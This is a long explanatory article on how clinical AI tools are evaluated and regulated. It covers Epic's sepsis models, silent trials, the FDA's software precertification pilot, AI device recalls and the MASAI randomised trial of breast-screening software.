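External studies of this first version have reported AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The results depend partly on the hospital. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. But Kamran and colleagues got a range of AUCs just as wide from one hospital's patients by changing only which scores they counted.

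### Epic's reply

Epic objected mainly to the alert threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said they had also picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

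The figure of 183 comes from the study and corresponds to the five patients in the example above. The point about the threshold is weaker. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, so 6 was within its range. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Raising the threshold would not change the AUC of 0.63.

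A later study of five hospitals tested thresholds of 8 to 10. At those thresholds, according to EHRIntelligence, the model raised fewer false alarms than older bedside scoring systems, but it missed more cases than two of them and warned later. This time Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the thresholds were several points higher than most of its customers used. Epic described the trade-off correctly in both of its replies, but in neither did it name a threshold at which the first version would have caught most cases early without a large number of false alarms.

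Singh was more generous to Epic than much of the press was. He said that the company wasn't wrong in its analysis, and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. In his view, Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. If he is right, Epic may have honestly reported figures that were of little use to a hospital. Singh also argued that Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because the company controls the platform through which rival models reach its customers.

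Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its alert to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study compared patients before and after the alert's introduction and used billing codes to identify sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, see a serious risk of bias in this design. When a hospital launches a sepsis campaign, its staff notice milder cases. If 10 of 100 known sepsis patients die one year, and the next year has the same outcomes plus 50 newly diagnosed mild cases with one death, the death rate falls from 10% to about 7% even though no one was saved. According to Dutta and colleagues, the Prisma Health study is the only one so far to suggest that Epic's model improves outcomes.

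### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. The changes address much of the criticism. Hospitals train the new version on their own patients' records, and it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. That definition, Sepsis-3, requires both signs of a suspected infection and failing organs.

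In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the illness, the AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

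The difference between these figures and the 0.63 from 2021 is not all due to the new software. The later study used another definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. On the later study's encounters, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at all four sites.

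False alarms remain common. When the researchers set the model's threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or face far more alerts. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour, before they had a usable score.

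According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review in which Northwell Health researchers pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, and the tools for predicting readmissions and end-of-life care also fell short of Epic's ranges. Epic answered that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had passed an independent test. Epic's defence of the new model is fair, but it doesn't help patients at hospitals that still use the original.

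### Testing before anyone sees the alerts

Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke Health built for its own hospitals, has been tested at a new site. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 205,005 emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community hospital system that had played no part in building it. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites, which shows that a good result at one hospital can carry over to another. However, the team included researchers from Duke, so the test was external but not fully independent. Like the tests of Epic's second version, it also included emergency patients, which makes a high score easier to reach. The test used past records, so it couldn't show whether the model would work with data as they arrive on a busy ward.

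In a silent trial, a system runs on live patients, but nobody treating them sees its output. The hospital stores each score and later compares it with what happened to the patient. Late laboratory results and missing entries affect the scores just as they would in real use, but a bad prediction can't harm anyone.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, before deciding whether to use it. They trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes without any clinician seeing the results. The AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because two-thirds of the encounters were people who went home from the emergency department,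 few of whom had sepsis. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would overestimate how well the model works on its wards.

The hospitals also learned from the trial how much work the alert would create. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would have flagged 21% of all encounters, and staff would have had to check nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers scored the same predictions against two other official definitions of sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They also repeated the test the first version had failed, and found little or no drop in AUC when they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.75.

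A similar trial of the first version would have shown within a month that the model missed most patients with sepsis. Michigan Medicine had about 240 cases of sepsis a month, and with that many cases, an observed sensitivity of 33% has a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 39%. The trial would also have shown that the model triggered alerts for nearly one patient in five. A small hospital with 20 cases a month would need a year to collect as many cases, or could pool its results with other hospitals.

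The result of a silent trial depends on how the hospital scores it, though. If Michigan had counted every score up to discharge, it would have found an AUC of 0.87 and might have concluded that Epic had understated the model's accuracy. To avoid this, a hospital has to define sepsis by clinical signs and count only the scores from before staff began to act. Even then, it would need a randomised trial to learn whether the alerts help patients, because nobody responds to alerts in a silent trial.

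A silent trial is much easier to run before a hospital starts using an alert than afterwards. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version, they couldn't run both models silently because all four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts. They had to judge the new model while doctors were responding to its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, those orders help determine whether the patient counts as a sepsis case, so a false alarm can look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

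## The American attempt to certify software companies instead of products

Outside studies and silent trials examine one product at a time, and evaluators must repeat much of the work when the developer changes the software. Between 2017 and 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and much medical software, explored whether it could review individual products less closely if the company proved that it builds software carefully. The FDA called this approach precertification.

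### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

The scheme would have changed a system that already relies a good deal on trust. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. This roughly means that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences do not raise new kinds of safety question. The law does not require the manufacturer to test the product on patients first.

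A new product can therefore rely on the track record of an older one, even a competitor's. That is reasonable when the two are similar. But manufacturers can also build chains in which each product resembles the one before it, and the first and last products in a long chain may have little in common.

A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification instead. The FDA creates a new category for the device and writes the conditions that devices in the category must meet. Later products from any manufacturer can then use the first one as their predicate, which caused the pilot a lot of trouble.

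The FDA argued that the framework needed to change because Congress wrote it in 1976 with hardware in mind. Software developers revise their products repeatedly after release and can often fix faults quickly. Reviewers who examine one version before sale learn little about how the company will handle later ones.

### How the pilot worked

The FDA enrolled nine companies, including Apple. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains that a US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to put the same questions to ten or more organisations, so the FDA stopped at nine.

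Each company was to begin with an "excellence appraisal". In the early trials, FDA staff spent three or four days on site. They later did most of the work through documents and remote meetings, partly because of the pandemic. They looked at twelve areas, including leadership, risk management, outside suppliers and testing, and talked to employees ranging from security engineers to customer service staff. The company was supposed to show five qualities: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture".

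The FDA wanted numbers as well as interviews, so it collected the indicators that software companies use to monitor themselves. It found more than 250, many of them overlapping, and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty update). One indicator is the share of repaired defects that stay repaired. A company that fixed 200 defects and reopened 10 of them would score 95%.

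A company that passed would then get a "streamlined review" of each product. Reviewers would no longer ask for documents about the company's general practices, because the appraisal had covered those. The depth of the remaining review would depend on the product's risk. Once the product was on sale, the company would keep reporting data on how the product performed.

To test whether this gave reviewers enough information, the FDA ran the new process alongside the old one, using both applications it had already decided and new De Novo applications from volunteers. It assembled a mock package for each product from the appraisal and parts of the ordinary application, had staff review it, and compared the result with the ordinary review. The mock decision had no legal effect, and every product still had to pass the ordinary review.

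The mock reviews showed how hard it is for one official to pass on trust in a company to another. Reviewers found an appraisal useful either as a plain statement that the company was certified, with no expectation that they would check the basis for it, or as a detailed report they could study alongside the product. Summaries of medium length "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly among reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Similarly, a hospital that receives a one-page certificate from a supplier can accept it or ask for the evidence, and a paragraph of reassurance doesn't help it do either.

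### Three premises and the evidence for them

The FDA listed the premises behind the scheme in an appendix to its final report. In plainer words, they are:

1. Companies that consistently follow good processes for developing, monitoring and maintaining software produce safe and effective software.
2. Some of the information that reviewers request for each product describes how the company works in general, and applies to its other products too.
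3. Making sure that a company keeps following and improving its processes can be more effective and efficient than reviewing this information afresh for every product.

The scheme depends on the claim that good processes yield safe products, and the pilot barely tested it. The FDA found that some companies could show only that their staff followed written procedures, while others could show that they had used their own data to improve a device. But the final report does not compare these levels of maturity with how accurate or safe the products turned out to be, nor does it describe a company failing its appraisal. The participants were volunteers who presumably expected to do well, so the pilot probably included too few bad developers to show whether appraisals can distinguish them from good ones.

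There is also reason to doubt that the claim holds for clinical accuracy, even if it holds for crashes and security holes, because most of the indicators measure whether software does what its designers intended. A company could score well on defects, rollbacks and the rest while selling a product like Epic's first sepsis model, which was trained on an unhelpful definition of sepsis. The appraisal also covered whether companies tested their products with people like the intended users, which would catch some mistakes of this kind, but somebody still has to read the test to know whether it was a good one.

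The idea that some evidence applies to all of a company's products did better, as the FDA concluded that reviewers can use information about development processes for several devices at once. A company probably tracks versions of its code the same way for a heart monitor as for a skin-cancer app, so a reviewer learns little from reading about it twice.

However, the shared evidence did not include what reviewers most needed to know about a product. An earlier progress report, the FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), describes reviews in which the agency masked part of the usual software documentation. Documents connecting a product's clinical evaluation and performance with its intended use proved essential. The appraisal added context, but the FDA found "variability" in which masked details reviewers needed to reach a result comparable to an ordinary review, and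 it was still looking for the cause. It is hard to write a rule that lets companies leave out documents if nobody can say in advance which ones an appraisal makes unnecessary.

The pilot's one useful result on continuous oversight was that the FDA learned more from indicators that showed a process working over time than from a company's written procedures alone. A buyer auditing a supplier could apply this by asking for two years of defect records instead of the quality manual. But this result compares two ways of appraising a company, while the pilot's premise was about appraising companies versus reviewing products. The pilot never ran long enough, or with enough devices on the market, to make that comparison.

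The 2020 report also shows that continuous data might miss whether a product benefits patients' health. Companies had plenty of measures of how people used their products and how quickly staff dealt with safety risks, but measures of health benefit were harder to find. A developer that learns within an hour that its app has crashed might never learn that the app has been falsely reassuring people who are ill.

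### What an appraisal could not replace

The FDA's main finding was that an organisational appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the individual product "for all moderate-risk devices". The agency added that these product-level reviews are particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices.

The phrase "for all moderate-risk devices" could mean that an appraisal is never enough for a moderate-risk device, or that it is enough for some but not all. The FDA did not name any device for which an appraisal would be enough. It said more work was needed before it could identify even low-risk devices that might go on sale after an appraisal alone.

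The agency still saw a use for appraisals. A robust one could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal can't reveal. For example, a reviewer may not need to reread a company's account of how it manages code, but would still need to check whether a particular program finds tumours.

That division seems right, and was probably predictable before the pilot. Clinical performance depends on the patients, the condition and the data, which all vary between one company's products. The FDA explains that the right approach to cybersecurity varies too, because products differ so much in use and technology. This is more surprising, since one might expect a company with good security habits to apply them everywhere.

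### A small pilot without the legal powers it needed

These findings rest on little evidence, as the FDA acknowledged. Nine companies produced few suitable devices, especially since the agency could formally apply the new approach only to products on the De Novo route. The final report omits how often the mock and ordinary reviews agreed, so readers can't tell whether the new process nearly worked or failed badly.

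The appraisals also started without fixed criteria, because the FDA didn't want to settle the design too early. That is defensible when exploring an idea, but it made the results too vague to support regulatory decisions. Two teams could visit the same company, look at different things and both be satisfied. The FDA concluded that any regular scheme would need elements defined in advance and specially trained teams.

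The FDA also could not compel participants to hand over anything that existing law didn't already require, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. If the agency had approved an appraised company's app through the De Novo route under conditions written for the pilot, those conditions would have applied to every later manufacturer with an equivalent app, including those that had never taken part. The FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need an act of Congress.

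Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, had raised the legal problem four years earlier, in an October 2018 letter to the FDA. They wrote shortly after the agency had cleared an electrocardiogram sensor in Apple's watch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senate Democrats question if FDA's digital health pre-certification will 'compromise public safety'*. The FDA had stressed that it would work within its current authority. The senators were right to reply that it was unclear which authority that was, a response recorded in *Senators urge FDA to clarify intentions* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

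The FDA replied in June 2019 that precertification was critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field, MedTech Dive reported, but the three senators wrote again with 18 detailed questions. One of their objections was that participants had to share performance analytics every quarter, but the agency did not intend to collect the raw data behind them, according to Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*. A company that calculates its own complaint rate decides what counts as a complaint, and without the raw data, a regulator would find it hard to notice if the company had left out complaints it should have counted.

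Although the pilot failed, its supporters were right that reviewing a product once, before sale, is a weak safeguard when the product will change every month. The appraisals let FDA staff see automated testing and live data on malfunctions that an ordinary application might never have shown them. The pilot therefore makes a much stronger case for adding company oversight to product review than for replacing product review with it.

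### One earlier clearance as a ticket for the next product

Proposals to lighten reviews have recurred. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the government proposed ending 510(k) review for broad classes of products, including AI imaging software, and the Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. The exemptions would have applied regardless of who made the product.

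An October 2025 petition came closer to the idea behind precertification. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, asked the FDA to exempt certain image-reading products if the manufacturer already had at least one clearance for a related type of product. The manufacturer would also have to monitor the product after sale, train users and publish information about it, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

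The company argues that patients are going without care that AI could help provide. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, it cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says that AI helps with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. If those figures are right, slow reviews lead to late diagnoses that nobody counts. But the figures don't show that a company with one clearance will get its next product right.

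The petition asked for more trust than the pilot had, on less evidence. Precertification would have sent officials to examine how a company works. The petition would have replaced that examination with one earlier clearance, which is a very short track record. Many companies have only one clearance. Of the 740 companies with AI devices on the FDA's list by the end of 2025, 502 had only one such device, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed count.

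The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover improvements to old products and also entirely new ones, which could have new architectures or new sources of data. The petition received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and the FDA turned it down on April 1, 2026.

The FDA's refusal letter, quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, contains better evidence on track records than anything in the pilot. The FDA looked at every application it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of them on hold at some stage, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had clearance for a similar kind of product but still failed to submit an adequate test the next time.

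This evidence covers one product code and comes from an agency defending its own reviews. A hold can also concern something small, and the manufacturers did eventually obtain clearance. Even so, if one earlier clearance were a reliable sign of competence, at least a few of the experienced companies would probably have avoided a hold over their tests.

The FDA also explained why a company's skill with one product may not carry over to another. Detection software marks places on an image that may be abnormal, whereas some diagnostic software scores a finding that the radiologist has already identified. The two need different tests, but under the petition a clearance for one would have counted towards the other. A company that moves to a new disease also needs new data, a new standard for judging which answers are correct, and people who understand how doctors treat that disease.

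Harrison.ai's petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true condition is often unknown when the software gives its answer. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. When errors stay hidden, a developer's reputation and monitoring after sale are both less reliable guides to how well a product works.

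The FDA recommended an existing tool, the predetermined change control plan, for companies that mainly want to update a product without a new review each time. The manufacturer describes in advance what it intends to change and how it will test the changes, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. This addresses the complaint about speed that led to the pilot, and it keeps the evidence tied to one device.

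The FDA's latest thinking also focuses on the device, whoever made it. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and suggested assessing their competence somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. As Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, a device would first face benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. Its performance would then have to be confirmed under real or clinically representative conditions, with methods that might range from a test on old patient records or a silent trial to a randomised trial. The paper, which received more than 500 comments, does not commit the agency to any policy.

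### Recalls of AI devices

If appraisals and earlier clearances are poor guides to the next product, perhaps past failures are a better guide to which developers to trust. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, and doesn't always require hospitals to send the product back.

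Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events. Each event pairs one recall number with one device, so a fault that affects three products counts three times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the events. The manufacturers attributed another 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, which a clinical test of the software would probably not have caught.

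Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. The share of early recalls is higher than it would be with longer follow-up, because a device cleared at the start of 2024 could not yet have had a late one.

Lee and colleagues then asked which devices were more likely to be recalled. They checked the FDA's public summaries for clinical validation and noted whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. They reported their results as odds ratios. If 4% of validated devices are recalled, the odds are 4 to 96, and an odds ratio of 2.8 raises them to about 11 to 96, or a recall rate of a little over 10%.

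| Characteristic | Odds ratio for any recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No reported clinical validation | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Publicly traded manufacturer | 5.9 | 2.4 to 14.6 |

The associations in the table don't establish that testing prevents recalls or that big companies make worse devices. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and for whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020 or later, but not for how many people used it, and wider use exposes more faults. For example, if two equally good programs have a flaw that shows up once in 50,000 scans, a small company's version that reads 5,000 scans a year has about a 10% chance of showing the flaw that year, while a large company's version that reads 500,000 would show it about ten times.

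The recall figures fit this explanation. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recalls and 98.7% of recalled units, so their average recall covered nearly seven times as many units as other companies' did. How widely hospitals used the devices may also explain part of the 2.8 figure for validation, because recalls of devices without validation averaged 12,193 units, against 6,523 for validated devices.

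Another weakness is that the analysis grouped together all devices cleared from 2020 to 2024, although the oldest had had more than four years to be recalled and the newest only a few months. If validation became more or less common over that period, the comparison would be biased.

Companies may also differ in how they report faults. A large company with a complaints department is more likely to hear of a fault and report it, while a small one may fix the same fault in an ordinary update. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that were not labelled as recalls. To that extent, a recall can be a sign of a conscientious manufacturer. Similarly, a company with "no reported validation" may have run a test that the public summary leaves out.

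Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early, and say that this needs further study. That may be true, but a stock listing is a poor measure of reputation, because a little-known start-up can be public and a famous family-owned manufacturer can be private. The listed companies also differed from one another. Clinical validation was lacking for 77.7% of recalled devices from established public companies, 96.9% of those from smaller public companies, and 40% of those from private companies.

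The validation result is the more useful of the two because it has a plausible mechanism. Diagnostic errors caused most of the recalls, and a clinical test can catch such errors before they affect patients. A hospital has good reason to ask why a device has no published test, though it shouldn't expect a test to cut the odds of a recall by nearly two-thirds. To estimate the real effect, researchers would have to compare devices that do the same job and count faults per thousand patients, which would require manufacturers to disclose how often hospitals use their products.

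## Breast-screening software tested in a randomised trial

Few AI products have had as thorough a clinical test as Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that checks mammograms for cancer. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to have their mammograms read with or without the program's help. They then followed the women for two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

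In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's first report, cites an estimate that the second reader finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and more than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer. A program that could pick out the mammograms needing a second reader would save much work, but if it picked badly, cancers that a second reader would have caught could be missed.

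### Evidence from stored images

Before MASAI, nearly all the evidence came from retrospective tests, in which researchers run software on old mammograms and compare its output with what later happened to the women. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this for 429 women with interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. In tests by other teams, the version of Transpara that MASAI later used gave its highest risk score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of interval cancers.

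A retrospective test is quick, endangers nobody and can expose a bad program. But when software flags a mammogram that both radiologists cleared, researchers often can't tell whether it found a missed cancer or raised a false alarm, because nobody examined the woman further at the time (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). A high score on a stored image also doesn't show that a radiologist would have acted on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, even with hindsight, saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases.

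Reader studies are somewhat closer to practice. Radiologists read a set of stored images, and researchers compare their accuracy with the software's, or with their own when the software helps them. These studies can show how people respond to the software's marks, but the set often contains far more cancers than a normal day's work, and no patient suffers if a reader makes a mistake.

An older generation of software shows why such evidence isn't enough. Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, was used for years before deep learning. In one study that Lång and colleagues cite, radiologists detected 34% more in situ cancers after the software was introduced, though that increase could have been chance. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The radiologists found no more invasive cancers. False alarms also rose, and Lång and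 colleagues conclude that using this software in screening could not be justified.

### How the trial worked

The hospital's image archive assigned each woman to a group at random after a radiographer had taken her mammogram. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, although the radiologists did. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without software. In the other group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the number of readers:

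- At scores of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- At a score of 10, two radiologists read it.

The radiologists could see the score. At scores of 8 or more, they first read the image without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. For the riskiest 1%, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false. The researchers expected the scores to influence the radiologists, and wanted them to be more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise needless alarms about low-risk ones.

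The trial tested the software under representative conditions. It excluded no one who was eligible for screening, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read, so that the best readers would not all read for the same group. A cancer charity and public bodies funded the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

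Removing a reader could have harmed women if the software had performed worse than expected. The researchers therefore planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women. They could stop the trial if radiologists working with the software found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. Those radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the standard group, and the trial continued.

That check came rather late. If the detection rate in the software group had been 3 per 1,000, readers would already have detected about 80 fewer cancers than usual. A check after half as many women would have been enough to reveal a drop that large, because a difference between 60 cancers and 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Throughout the trial, the researchers also monitored the share of women called back. A fall in that share could have warned them earlier that readers might be missing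 cancers.

### Why the main outcome was interval cancers

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved. Some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, which finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers, the ones that appear between screenings. Deaths would be the best measure, but they take many years to count. Interval cancers are a compromise because they appear within about two years and tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

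MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers use this design when the new method has some other advantage, which in MASAI was less work for radiologists. The margin was 20% more interval cancers. To allow for chance, the entire 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates between the groups had to stay below 1.2.

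Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it:

1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just below the margin of 1.2, so the software passed. The software group had 155 interval cancers per 100,000 women, compared with 176 in the standard group. If we take the standard group's rate as fixed, the confidence interval runs from 62 fewer cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more, and the margin allowed 35 more.

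The trial therefore shows that interval cancers probably did not increase much, but it does not show that they fell. Several reports presented the 12% difference as a benefit. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it a "clinically relevant improvement". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately describes the fall as nonsignificant.

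No statistical rule requires a 20% margin, and the same data would have failed the test with a margin of 10%. For every 100,000 women screened, a programme saves about 92,000 readings, roughly a year's work for one radiologist at 50 readings an hour, but risks up to 35 more interval cancers. Programmes with a severe shortage of radiologists may accept this trade-off more readily than the women they screen.

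### Detection, false alarms and workload

The other main results come from Gommers and colleagues and from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| Outcome | With software | Standard reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
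| False alarms per 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

Radiologists made 61,248 readings with the software and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved is an estimate.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software (95% interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Sensitivity also rises with the other extra cancers, whether they would have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early may help, or would never have caused trouble.

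The types of cancer suggest that many of the early finds were worthwhile. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, and about half of that increase was in the most aggressive grade, with none in the least aggressive. The next round of screening should help settle the matter, because if the software merely found cancers sooner, radiologists should then find fewer in the group screened with it.

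The software was also good at sorting women by risk. In the safety analysis, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in only six of them. Among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, they found 208 cancers, or one in every 14 women. A radiologist read all of the low-risk images, so MASAI did not test whether anyone needs to read them.

### Other countries and routine use

All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, on images from one type of mammography machine, with one version of one program. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Less experienced readers might raise more false alarms, or defer too much to a low score. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.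 The trial has not shown any effect on deaths. A full analysis of its costs was still under way when the final results came out, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

Eisemann and colleagues studied a much more varied setting in Germany, with more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. The software was Vara, made by a German company whose staff helped run the study. It tagged images that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the software had rated highly suspicious, it alerted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in images that the software had tagged as normal.

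Detection was 17.6% higher with the software (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no significant change in the share of women called back. However, the radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it to read images tagged "normal", then switched to their old program for the harder ones. This left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, a gain of about 8%. The correction is reasonable, and the researchers' checks supported it, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. MASAI assigned women to the software at random, so it needed no such correction.

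The German study strengthens the case that software can help outside one expert centre. It had no results on interval cancers when published. In situ cancers increased from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, which raises the same worry about overtreatment.

Other trials give software a larger role. In ScreenTrustCAD, which Eisemann and colleagues summarise, one radiologist with software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%) and called back 4% fewer women. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader. Replacing the second reader differs from how Transpara was used in Sweden, so it needs its own evidence.

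### Whether trials are too slow for software

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Software changes much faster. During the 20 months of the German study, Vara went through ten updates, three of which changed its AI models. A hospital that waits for a trial like MASAI may get excellent evidence about a version it can no longer buy, while its patients go without a tool that might have helped them.

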